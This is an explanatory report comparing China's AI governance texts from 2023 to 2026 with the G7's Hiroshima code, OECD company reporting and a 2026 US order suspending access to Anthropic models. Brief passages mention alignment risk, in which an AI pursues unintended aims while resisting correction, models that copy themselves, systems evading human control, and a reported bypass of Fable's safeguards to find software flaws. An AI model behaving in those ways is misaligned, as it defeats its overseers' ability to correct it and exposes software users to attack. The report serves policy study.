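# China's position on AI safety compared with the G7 and other international forums

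## What does "AI safety" mean in these talks, and which forums are involved?

In AI safety diplomacy, governments try to agree on how to prevent AI systems from causing harm through accidents, deliberate misuse or loss of control, where people can no longer direct or stop a system. Two of the main texts date from October 2023. That month China issued the Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of general principles for governing AI internationally, and the leaders of the Group of Seven (G7), a club of rich democracies, endorsed guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The number of forums has grown quickly since. In the summer of 2026, the G7 met at Évian in France, the United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, and 29 states signed an agreement in Shanghai to found an AI organisation that China had proposed.

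Much depends on the United States and China. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the UN's scientific panel on AI that the United States holds about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. China is not in the G7 but leads the new organisation in Shanghai, which the United States, a G7 member, has stayed out of.

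### One Chinese word for safety and security

In English, AI safety usually means protecting people from harm that AI systems might cause, while AI security means protecting the systems from theft, tampering and attack. Chinese has one word for both, *anquan* (安全), and officials also use it for national security and public order.

Official English translations have rendered the same Chinese term as both "secure" and "safety". The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) asks countries to make AI technology "more secure, reliable, controllable, and equitable". In the Chinese text, the first of these four qualities is *anquanxing* (安全性), the noun formed from *anquan*. The ministry's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) uses the same four Chinese nouns, but its English version translates the first as "safety". The translators may have had a foreign audience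 in mind when they changed the word. Because the Chinese term stayed the same, the change is not evidence of a new policy, although someone who read only the English might conclude that Beijing had moved from security to safety.

The practice is also inconsistent. China (2025) submitted a bilingual collection of its AI texts to a UN commission on science and technology. At the end of one of these texts, a 2024 plan on helping poorer countries use AI, the English version has "safety and security" for the single Chinese word *anquan*.

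A Chinese promise of "safe" AI can refer to protection against a model failing, hackers breaking into it, or it producing politically unwelcome text. Chinese technical documents cover all three. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes a framework that two Chinese technical bodies released in September 2025, which groups nearly thirty risks under "safety". They include help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, loss of human control, faults that spread from open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run), and politically sensitive content. The framework is not binding, and Sheehan and Singer point out that control of political content has been the main driver of China's binding rules.

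Alex Colville, in China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), puts much more weight on that last point. Colville looked at a standard issued in March 2025 that requires developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, refresh it monthly and check their models against 31 risks. Violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity, head the list. Ten of the 17 companies that had signed a Chinese AI safety pledge in December 2024 contributed to the standard, and Colville infers that "safety" in the pledge should be read in light of it. The two accounts mostly agree on the facts, including that content control comes first and that binding rules reflect this. They differ on how much common ground China has with the West. Colville, writing in July 2025, before the September framework, urged caution about claims that China shares Western concerns over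 catastrophic risks. Sheehan and Singer, writing in October, treat the framework, with its new material on weapons and loss of control, as a possible preview of future standards.

"Controllable", another of the four qualities, has a similar problem. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes in DigiChina's *Forum* on the 2026 World AI Conference that Chinese policymakers may use the word to mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. At that conference in July 2026, President Xi Jinping spoke of "loss of control" (*shikong*, 失控), the first time he is known to have used the phrase about AI in particular. The phrase is much narrower than "controllable", but Arcesati doubts that it proves a worry about AI systems with aims of their own.

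English usage shifts as well. The US government has renamed its main centre for testing advanced models from the AI Safety Institute to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and a presidential order of June 2026 deals mostly with cyber capabilities. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that US and Chinese officials could misunderstand each other if one side uses "AI safety" to mean cyber defence and the other uses it to mean access to models for evaluation.

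### The G7, a club without legal powers

The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also takes part. All the member countries except Canada first met in 1975 at Rambouillet, outside Paris, after the oil crisis, and Canada joined a year later. According to the French Foreign Ministry's *France's action in the G7* (2026), the group has no legal existence or permanent secretariat. The presidency rotates every year, and the country that holds it hosts the summit and decides which non-members to invite.

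The G7 has no formal entry criteria, but every member is a wealthy democracy, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Does the G7 Do?*, and the French ministry lists democracy, human rights and free markets as the values underlying the group's discussions. China is a one-party state. The members once made an exception for Russia, which they admitted in 1998 in the hope of drawing it closer to the West and suspended in 2014 over Crimea. Before the Évian summit, France considered inviting China as a guest but did not, and President Emmanuel Macron held a virtual meeting with a Chinese vice premier instead. IDDRI, a French policy institute, nonetheless says China chose to stay on the sidelines of a club it considers hostile.

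The G7 cannot pass laws. Its influence comes from what its members control. They produced about 45% of the world's output in 2025, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, three of the leading developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), have their headquarters in G7 countries. The heads of all three joined a working session with the G7 leaders at Évian, which the G7 Research Group (2026) records as a first. Members can also write an agreed text into their own laws or set up an institution based on it. For example, the G7 started the Financial Action Task Force, whose standards against money laundering are now followed by countries far outside the group.

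The nearest equivalent for AI is the Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary code for developers with a reporting scheme. CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process* counts 66 countries in the "Friends Group" that supports it. It is doubtful how far the process will follow the money-laundering precedent. Tanner and colleagues observe that the leaders' texts from Évian did not mention it, and the summit ended without a joint communiqué for the second year running. The members also do not always treat one another as insiders. Shortly before the summit, Washington barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's most powerful models, and Euronews (2026) reported that the allies had realised that they, like everyone else, could lose access to American technology at a moment's notice.

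### Four kinds of forum

**Closed clubs** choose their own members. They include the G7 and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose 38 mostly rich members use it to compare policies and agree on standards. OECD staff run the reporting scheme for the Hiroshima code, and OECD (2026) announced a second version in May aimed partly at smaller firms. China belongs to neither club, but it does belong to the G20 and BRICS, which are also closed. The G20 brings together most of the largest economies. Brazil, Russia, India and China started BRICS, which has since added South Africa, Indonesia and several other countries.

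**Open summits** have no members. The series began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Each summit has a different host, which invites governments, companies and researchers and asks the governments to endorse a statement. China took part in the Paris summit of February 2025. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reports that leading Chinese institutions used the occasion to launch the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network presented abroad as China's counterpart to the government-backed institutes that test advanced models in Britain, the United States and elsewhere.

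**Universal bodies** are open to every state, which in practice means the United Nations and its agencies. All 193 UN members could take part in the Global Dialogue on 6 and 7 July 2026, alongside companies, academics and civil society. A panel of 40 experts supplied a scientific report but declined to recommend policies, saying that this would politicise the evidence. Six months of consultations beforehand drew more than 1,500 written submissions. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments were the only group to put capacity building first, meaning help for countries to acquire the skills, computing power and institutions that AI requires. Most other groups put safety first. In a forum where each government has an equal voice, a country that offers training and infrastructure therefore starts with an advantage over one that offers a safety code. The Dialogue's mandate currently runs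 only to a second session in New York in May 2027.

**Organisations that China founded** are the newest kind of forum. The main one is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos among the founders. China also announces much of its AI diplomacy at the World AI Conference (WAIC), an annual event in Shanghai that foreign delegates attend but that has no member states.

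### Endorsing, signing and ratifying

Governments can support a text in ways that differ greatly in legal force. When a government endorses a statement, it gives political backing that no court can enforce, and it risks only embarrassment if it changes its mind. The G7 leaders endorsed the Hiroshima code in this sense.

Signing an agreement is more formal. A minister or envoy signs a treaty on the state's behalf, and under the law of treaties the state must then avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. In most cases, the treaty does not bind the state until it ratifies, which means completing its domestic procedure and formally accepting the treaty as binding. Some states use a simpler procedure, called acceptance or approval, to the same effect. The treaty must also enter into force, often after a fixed number of states have ratified.

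Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the WAICO agreement for China on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, then approved it, and by 9 November China had become the first country to ratify, according to Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026). By then the number of signatories had risen from 29 to 38. Russia's government accepted the agreement by a decree that took effect on 26 November, as Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) reported. Signing only declares an intention, and far fewer than 38 states had bound themselves by then.

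News reports blur the terms because officials sometimes hold signing ceremonies for texts with no legal force. The declaration behind Pax Silica, a US-led group on chip and AI supply chains, has 24 signatories but is not legally binding. Legal force is also a poor measure of how demanding a text is. A treaty that sets up an organisation can bind its members to fund and run it without restricting AI developers, while a voluntary code may set out in detail how developers should test their models.

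| Forum | Kind | Year founded | Does China belong? | Do its texts on AI bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 | Closed club | 1975 | No | No |
| OECD | Closed club | 1961 | No | No |
| G20 | Closed club | 1999 | Yes | No |
| BRICS | Closed club | 2009 | Yes, as a founder | No |
| AI summits | Open summit | 2023 | No membership; China has attended | No |
| UN Global Dialogue | Universal body | 2025 (first session 2026) | Yes, as a UN member | No |
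| WAICO | Founded by China | 2026 | Yes, as founder and host | The founding agreement binds states that ratify or accept it, once in force |

### Who speaks for China

Four Chinese government bodies appear most often in this diplomacy, and their jobs at home differ.

The Ministry of Foreign Affairs negotiates and signs for China, and publishes the official translations. Deputy Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu spoke for China when the UN launched the Global Dialogue in September 2025 (Ma, 2025, *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*). But the ministry has little influence over domestic AI policy. The Asia Society judges that it lacks the technical capacity, rank and budget to direct the agencies that control that policy, and that it relies on outside experts, notably at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

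The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates online content, data and algorithms. Developers must register public chatbots with it and pass its security assessments before launch. Its director, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Communist Party's Propaganda Department, which helps explain why political content ranks so high in Chinese safety standards. The agency also guided the 2025 framework on weapons misuse and loss of control, and in July 2026 it released an initiative on the international governance of AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own.

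The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, deals at home with data centres, investment and industrial strategy, and much less with the safety of frontier models. Its role abroad is recent. Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) reported that on 17 July 2026 the commission and other departments issued a plan for international cooperation in eight areas, including data, computing power and open-source development.

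The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles industrial policy and technical standards. It was the designated host of the July 2026 meeting of digital and AI ministers from APEC, the forum of Pacific-rim economies. At a UN agency's summit in Geneva that month, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body linked to the ministry, invited organisations worldwide to pool their methods for testing AI models.

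Other agencies are sometimes involved. A vice minister of science and technology represented China at the Paris summit, and the police, the intelligence service and the military all have a stake in AI, though they are rarely visible abroad. None of these bodies both evaluates frontier models and has authority over the rest, so a Chinese diplomat who agrees to wording on model testing must rely on other agencies in Beijing to carry it out. The Asia Society's analysts find the same gap between expertise and authority in Washington, where the officials who know most about testing models cannot regulate them.

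## What does Beijing propose?

China has issued at least one general text a year since October 2023 on how the world should govern AI, mostly at the July conference in Shanghai. These texts, none of which is a treaty, share three positions: every country has a right to develop AI, no country should put up barriers to keep others out, and the United Nations should have a central role. China's wording on safety has changed more than the rest, though not always in the same direction.

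### The 2023 Initiative

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at the Belt and Road Forum on 18 October 2023, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). The forum gathers countries that take part in China's overseas infrastructure programme, so the initiative's first audience was largely the developing world. Five days after the announcement, China's ambassador to the UN sent the text to the Secretary-General in a letter that the United Nations published as *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023).

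Much of the eleven-point Initiative published by the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs is about relations between states rather than AI systems. It calls for anyone who supplies AI abroad to obey local law and respect the receiving country's sovereignty, and for all countries to have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size or social system. China also opposes "exclusive groups" that hold others back and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. The Initiative names no country, but US limits on exporting advanced chips to China are the obvious example.

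The fifth point covers most of the safety proposals. China proposes testing AI systems according to their level of risk, and asks developers to make them easier to explain and predict and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". China's next two texts contain no wording as strong. But the phrase is one item in a list with accurate data and traceability, and China does not explain how a developer would show that a system was under control. In the last point, China supports talks within the UN on an international institution to govern AI.

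### Shanghai, 2024 and 2025

The Shanghai Declaration came out at the July 2024 conference, where Premier Li Qiang spoke (gov.cn, 2024). *China shows deep learning in shaping global AI governance* (Cai, 2024) describes it as an effort to extend the 2023 principles and put them into practice.

The main addition in the *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office, 2024) is a separate chapter on safety, the second of five. It covers data security and privacy first, then hacking, disinformation and the use of AI by terrorists and criminals. Human control is reduced to "human decision-making and supervision", and appears only as a condition for using AI to prevent AI risks. The Declaration also adds an offer to share methods for testing and certifying AI, a promise to consult the public, and a description of the UN as the "main channel" for governance. It uses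 "we agree" and "we resolve" throughout but lists no signatories, so it is hard to hold any particular government to it.

China published the Global AI Governance Action Plan on 26 July 2025. Its thirteen points include energy and water use, AI in public services, and the work of international standards bodies. In the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs version, the tenth point, on safety, proposes that countries share information about AI threats, prepare emergency responses, find ways to trace AI services, and spend more on research into making models safer and easier to interpret. The twelfth point, on capacity building, proposes platforms through which countries would recognise one another's safety assessments. If such a platform were built, a developer might not have to repeat the same test in every market.

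The plan lists "controllability" among its aims but does not use the phrases "human control" or "loss of control". China Daily (2025), a state-owned newspaper, said the plan's deepest contribution was to treat AI as a resource for global development, and placed "aligning AI with development goals" at the centre of the plan's six principles. In the official list that principle comes third, just ahead of safety and controllability. The newspaper's reading still seems right, because most of the plan's thirteen points are about building, sharing or using AI. Two months later China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published a follow-up devoted to such uses, the *AI+ International Cooperation Initiative* (2025).

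### Xi's speech of July 2026

In July 2026 Xi attended the Shanghai conference in person for the first time (Vaid, *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation*, 2026). The president of Kazakhstan, the prime ministers of Cambodia and Thailand and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, also spoke at the opening (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony*, 2026). Xi organised his keynote around four "observations", as the official English translation calls them (Xi, *Full text*, 2026).

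Xi first called AI a new engine of growth and said countries should encourage open-source development and use the technology across industry. His second point was about risk and human control. Third, he said that AI should not erode the diversity of civilisations and that humanity's common values should shape the values of AI. Fourth, on global governance, he recognised an "important role" for the UN, called for a framework based on consensus "at an early date", and urged help for the Global South so that AI does not create a "new historical injustice".

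In a short passage on risk, Xi asked countries to take seriously the "inherent and secondary risks" of AI. He said they should set up laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and should prevent misuse and ensure that AI is "always under human control". He then objected to "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and to placing one country's security above that of others, a familiar Chinese complaint about American technology restrictions. Near the end of the speech, he said that oversight of AI should be precise and effective, and that governments should "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

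Translators again differed over *anquan*. In the official English version, Xi asks how to ensure "security" when algorithms take part in decisions. The newsletter Sinocism's bilingual edition of Xi's *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) translates the word as "safety".

Xi did not define inherent (*neisheng*, 内生, roughly "arising from within") and secondary (*yansheng*, 衍生, "derived") risks. The best clue to their meaning is in the Chair's Statement, which China issued as host on the same day. Its passage on AI agents says that developers should strengthen an agent's *neisheng* safety and deal with the *yansheng* risks of its application. On this reading, an inherent risk lies in the system itself, for example a tendency to act outside its instructions. A secondary risk, such as the loss of jobs, follows from people using it.

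The only pledges in the speech that come with numbers are offers to other countries. Over the next five years China is to:

- provide developing countries with 5,000 places in AI training and seminar programmes;
- develop centres for cooperation on AI applications with six groups: BRICS, the African Union, the Arab League, the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and CELAC, which brings together Latin American and Caribbean countries;
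- enable 30 countries to use MAZU, an AI-powered weather-warning system.

These commitments are real but modest. The training offer averages 1,000 places a year for the whole developing world, and a seminar place counts the same as a longer course. Xi announced no budget, no locations for the centres and no list of the 30 countries. MAZU will be the easiest pledge to check, because a country either has access to the system or does not. Fudan University's *Advancing Inclusive AI Development through Global Governance* (2026) reports that Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN Secretary-General's technology envoy, cited MAZU at the conference as the kind of project that could deliver results soon. All three pledges are about spreading AI and the skills to use it, and none obliges China to test a model before release, report an accident or hold back a dangerous system.

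### The documents around the speech

The Chair's Statement goes further on safety than Xi did. In the Chinese text (CCTV News, *2026世界人工智能大会主席声明（全文）*, 2026), four of the fifteen points deal with safety. China warns in the statement that frontier AI could threaten finance, power, telecommunications and transport through its effect on cybersecurity. It wants the world's leading AI companies to proceed with caution, fit their large models with the necessary guardrails and deploy frontier models safely. It also wants clear limits on what AI agents may decide and do, and a way to trace their actions. In a point about terrorists and criminals, it proposes international mechanisms for crisis management and emergency response.

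The Kenyan broadcaster KBC headlined its story *Global leaders back new framework for AI governance at Shanghai Summit* (KBC, 2026), which probably overstates the standing of the chair's statement. By diplomatic convention, a chair's statement is the host's account of a meeting, and participants do not have to sign it. The English version, EIN Presswire's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), also differs in emphasis from the four safety points. Its introduction highlights capacity building and calls for urgent action on the uneven distribution of resources and power.

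The Cyberspace Administration's Global Cooperation Initiative on Mutual Trust, Interconnection and Interoperability of Intelligent Agents is more technical. It aims to let AI agents from different companies and countries identify one another, communicate and work together. China proposes common identity systems, open international standards and shared infrastructure, along with tools, training and funding for developing countries. CADE's *China proposes global cooperation initiative for AI agents* (2026) notes that the initiative is not binding.

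Safety is the sixth of ten points in the Chinese text, which the financial news outlet Yicai published as *《智能体互信互联互操作全球合作倡议》发布* (Yicai, 2026). The agency wants a safety framework for an agent's whole life cycle, responsible release, and respect for a "red line" of human dignity. The text does not mention loss of control. In the first point, the agency encourages research to move groups of agents from "controllable interaction" to "autonomous collaboration". The phrase describes a technical goal for how agents work with one another and need not mean that people should give up control. But agents that act together without step-by-step direction are harder to supervise, and the initiative has no counterpart to the limits on agents' decisions in the Chair's Statement.

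The agency also asks for respect for each country's "governance model and value choices". Johanna Costigan, in DigiChina's forum on the conference, thinks this language appeals to countries without frontier AI companies more than policymakers in Washington might assume. Costigan doubts, though, that China would put such respect ahead of its own political preferences, and gives the example of Taiwan. Taiwan is building a language model on local data to depend less on Chinese models, and it is hard to imagine Beijing supporting that effort.

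Part of the agents initiative already has a domestic counterpart. Within a week of the conference, *China unveils first national standard system for AI agent interconnection* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) reported seven national standards covering, among other things, agents' identities, their descriptions of what they can do, and their use of outside tools. Officials issued more than 2,000 identity codes at the launch event. They plan English, Russian and Arabic versions of the standards and cooperation with ASEAN countries. An identity code helps investigators find out which agent did something, but it doesn't show that the agent is safe.

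The National Development and Reform Commission's cooperation plan is mainly economic. The Chinese text, published by Yicai as *国家发改委发布人工智能合作发展行动计划* (2026), lists eight "actions". The commission wants to offer affordable computing services to developing countries, create trusted channels for moving data across borders, support local products based on open-source models, and train specialists jointly. The seventh action, cooperation on safety, covers sharing information on cyber threats, responding to emergencies, preventing misuse and making AI more transparent. Much of it repeats the 2025 Action Plan.

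The action plan has no targets, deadlines or budget, which hardly supports Zhou Mi's description of it as the "substantive implementation" of Xi's four points. Zhou, a researcher at an institute under China's commerce ministry, was speaking to Global Times for *China issues action plan for AI cooperation, development* (2026). Trivium China's *New Action Plan details China's Global South AI push* (2026) more persuasively describes the plan as, in effect, a to-do list for WAICO, although the commission never mentions the new organisation. If so, WAICO's members may add the detail later. For now, the closest thing to evidence that the plan is being carried out is a collection of ten stories about Chinese AI cooperation abroad, which the commission released alongside it, according to Xinhua's *AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan Released* (2026).

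The industry ministry guided another plan, on AI ethics. According to Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026), it calls on countries to act "in light of their national conditions", which leaves each government to decide how much to do.

### What changed between 2023 and 2026

| Text | Place of safety | Wording on control | Pledges with numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
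| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | Mainly point 5 of 11 | AI "always remains under human control" | None |
| Shanghai Declaration, July 2024 | Chapter 2 of 5 | "Human decision-making and supervision" | None |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025 | Point 10 of 13 | "Controllability" | None |
| Xi's speech, July 2026 | Second of 4 observations, and the closing passage | "Always under human control"; "forestall loss of control" | Training places; countries using MAZU |
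| Chair's Statement, July 2026 | Points 7 to 10 of 15 | Human control; limits on agents' decisions | None in the 15 points |
| Agents initiative, July 2026 | Point 6 of 10 | From "controllable interaction" to "autonomous collaboration" | None |
| Cooperation plan, July 2026 | Action 7 of 8 | "Controllable and trustworthy" AI, as an ethical principle | None |

The order of items in a list is only a rough measure of their importance, but the pattern is fairly clear. Human control was prominent at the start, became less prominent in 2024 and 2025, and returned in 2026 alongside loss of control. The change is strongest in the speech and the Chair's Statement. The two agency documents, which are closer to actual programmes, still list safety after standards, infrastructure and industry.

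Responsibility for control has also widened. In 2023 China assigned it to the organisations that develop AI. By 2026 Xi was describing monitoring, warnings and emergency plans as a job for governments, and the Chair's Statement added a specific duty of caution for leading companies. Xi's list covers handling danger as it emerges, but does not include a capability level at which development should stop or a body that would decide.

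China's wording on open-source AI has become more careful too. The 2023 Initiative plainly calls for AI to be made available to the public on open-source terms. In 2025 China added safety guidelines for open-source communities, and in the 2026 Chair's Statement it encourages open source "in a responsible manner" while respecting companies' own choices. In the DigiChina forum, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China explains that Chinese companies may find openness harder to sustain because frontier models cost more to train and become riskier to release as they grow more powerful. Schaefer nonetheless takes Xi's speech as a sign that Beijing is not ready to abandon openness.

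### How specialists read the new wording

Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a political-risk consultancy, sees a "subtle but meaningful" shift. In the same forum, Lu says Chinese leaders used to leave AI safety to the end of their remarks or mention it in passing. This time Xi featured it prominently, only days after discussing it at some length at a national science conference. Lu connects the change to the progress of Chinese models. While those models lagged, officials could treat the dangers of the most capable systems as distant.

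Despite her doubts about the phrase "loss of control", Rebecca Arcesati does not dismiss it. Xi had used it at a Politburo study session in January 2026, but about future technologies in general, so applying it to AI in a public speech was a real change. The mention of inherent risks might also reflect concern about flaws in model design and systems that behave unpredictably.

Arcesati's doubt is about alignment risk, the danger that an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend, perhaps while resisting correction. From an essay published the day before the speech in the Communist Party's main theory journal, Arcesati inferred a broader idea of human control, in which people also keep their own judgement and power in a world full of AI. A society could lose this kind of control by leaving too many decisions to machines, even if every machine followed its instructions.

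In his speech, Xi mentioned loss of control in a sentence about oversight and governance, but did not specify who might lose control of what. He could have meant an operator losing control of an agent or regulators losing control of an industry. The Chair's Statement comes closer to the researchers' concern, because limits on an agent's decisions would help against a system with unintended aims. But those limits would help just as much against hackers and careless users, so they are weak evidence of what Chinese leaders believe.

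Arcesati suggests watching whether the speech leads to more technical safety research or to tighter regulation of the industry. Schaefer expected tighter regulation, with more testing of models' capabilities before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish. Lu wrote in July 2026 that China still focused on the safety of applications and required fairly little of the companies that build the underlying models.

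## What have the G7 countries built, and how do they treat China?

The G7's main work on AI safety is the Hiroshima AI Process, which includes a voluntary code for developers. China is not part of it. By the summer of 2026, G7 leaders were more concerned with who could use the best American models, and they discussed China mainly as a competitor.

### The code of conduct

The Hiroshima AI Process began at the G7's Hiroshima summit in May 2023. According to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *AI Diplomacy*, the leaders wanted to consider how countries should govern generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and computer code. The process led to a short set of guiding principles for developers and a code of conduct that covers the same ground in more detail. The leaders welcomed both on 30 October 2023, twelve days after Xi announced China's Initiative. In their *Joint Statement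 by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023), they called on developers to commit to the code.

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* has eleven actions. Developers should:

1. identify, test for and reduce risks throughout development, including before release;
2. look for weaknesses and misuse after release;
3. publish what each system can and cannot do, and what people should use it for;
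4. share information on incidents with governments, researchers and other developers;
5. adopt and disclose policies for managing risk;
6. secure their models against hackers, thieves and disloyal staff;
7. help users recognise AI-generated content, for example through watermarks;
8. give priority to research on safety and security;
9. give priority to AI for problems such as climate change, health and education;
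10. help to develop and adopt international technical standards;
11. check the quality of training data, and protect personal data and intellectual property.

Most of the safety content is in the first action. Developers should combine their own tests with independent ones, run them in secure environments and repeat them at several stages. The risks they should consider include help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, damage to critical infrastructure, and models that copy themselves or train other models. That last risk is the closest the G7 came to addressing loss of control, a phrase that does not appear in the code. Like Xi in 2026, the leaders did not set a capability level at which a developer should stop.

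The code also includes political principles. Developers should respect democracy and human rights, and should not build systems that "undermine democratic values". A Chinese company could have trouble endorsing that language even if it ran all the tests in the code.

### The Friends Group

Japan launched the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group in May 2024 for governments that support "the spirit" of the process. Members take on few obligations. *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners’ Community* (2025), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists 57 countries and the EU. The list includes India, Kenya, Nigeria, Egypt, Viet Nam and the United Arab Emirates, but not China.

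By March 2026 the group had 66 members, according to *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (2026), published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Another 38 organisations, including AI companies and the World Bank, belonged to a parallel Partners' Community. Only 34 of the 66 members attended the meeting in Tokyo that month, but four of the nine countries that took part at ministerial level were from Southeast Asia: Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos and Malaysia. Brazil sent an observer.

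Indonesia and Laos later became founding signatories of WAICO, so at least some governments see no conflict between supporting the G7's code and joining China's organisation. They also have practical reasons to work with both sides. At the Tokyo meeting the World Bank announced an AI academy for developing countries, and in the same week Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs hosted AI officials from seven countries, six of them in Southeast Asia or neighbouring it by sea. Xi offered similar training in Shanghai four months later.

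### The company reports

The reporting scheme is the only part of the process in which developers are asked to show what they do. According to CAIDP, the OECD tried it out in 2024 with 20 organisations from ten countries. The scheme opened in February 2025. An organisation fills in a questionnaire about how it manages risk, and the OECD publishes the answers in full. Under the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, staff check that the organisation is eligible, that it has answered every question and that its links work, but not whether its answers are true.

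The first round produced 25 reports. On 28 May 2026 the OECD launched a second version with separate questions for companies that build models, companies that build applications on them, and companies that only use them. The second version also covers AI agents, and more than 50 organisations pledged to report under it.

By late November 2026 the OECD list had 60 reports, 35 of them published that year. They came from just over 40 organisations in eleven countries. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had each filed in both years. But fewer than half of the organisations that made the pledge in May had a new report on the list, and Mistral, France's best-known AI developer, was among those without one. The total is also a poor guide to how much frontier development the scheme covers, because the filers include the Paris transport operator and a Korean preparatory school.

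No Chinese company has filed a report. The eligibility rules published by the OECD require an organisation to be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that has formally adhered to the OECD's AI principles. China meets none of these conditions, so a laboratory in Beijing or Hangzhou would not qualify, though a foreign subsidiary of a Chinese company might. The absence of Chinese reports is therefore not evidence that Chinese developers would refuse to write them.

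Critics want the G7 to go beyond voluntary reports. Before the 2025 summit, CAIDP, a research and advocacy group in the Partners' Community, urged the leaders to turn the Hiroshima principles into enforceable law and to require developers to shut down systems that evade human control.

### From safety to growth

By then, the leaders were shifting their focus to AI adoption. At Kananaskis in Canada in June 2025, they issued a statement on "AI for Prosperity" and a plan to help businesses adopt AI. The plan gave the Hiroshima process a supporting role, as a way to "foster trust" in the technology. Digital matters as a whole made up 47% of all the commitments the leaders made that year, according to *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026).

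The G7 returned to AI security in 2026, but with a narrower focus. When its digital ministers met in Paris on 29 May, they made secure AI their first priority, ahead of adoption by small businesses. The dangers they named were design flaws, cyberattacks, and the misuse of AI to develop chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. This list was shorter than in 2023 and did not include models that copy themselves. The ministers also wrote of "secure, responsible and trustworthy" AI, where the leaders had written in 2023 of "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, though the change in wording proves little by itself.

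The ministers praised the new reporting scheme and planned talks with a network of government testing bodies on making risk assessments easier to compare. Much of the rest of their AI agenda was about adoption, including a tool for small firms to assess whether they are ready to use AI.

### The order to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, three days before the Évian summit, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. To ensure compliance, Anthropic switched off both models for every customer, including Americans, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter containing the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic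 Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

The letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards and use the model to find flaws in software. The company had reviewed a demonstration and said the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them too. It agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted them to do so through a transparent process set out in law.

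America's allies had no say in the decision, although Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before its release. Macron called the order a "strictly nationalist" reaction but welcomed the sign that Washington now saw a need for regulation, according to European Interest's *Macron urged collaboration on AI among democracies*.

### "Trusted partners" and the lunch at Évian

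The allies first responded by asking to regain access. At the opening dinner on 15 June, representatives of several countries discussed wider access with US officials, mainly Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Three diplomatic sources described the idea to Reuters, and The Straits Times ran the report as *G-7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models*. Washington would let selected "trusted partners" use the most advanced American models, partly so that they could strengthen their cyber defences against rivals such as China. One source said the partners could be either countries or companies. The difference matters because a scheme for companies would look much like Anthropic's arrangement before the order, when it had given Mythos to chosen organisations in more than 15 countries, while a scheme for countries would be closer to an alliance.

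On 17 June the leaders had lunch with eleven chief executives, and the talks lasted more than two hours. POLITICO's *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026) gives the most detailed account. Arthur Mensch of Mistral said afterwards that the leaders had not addressed the suspension "head-on". They talked instead about how far their countries' supply chains depend on one another.

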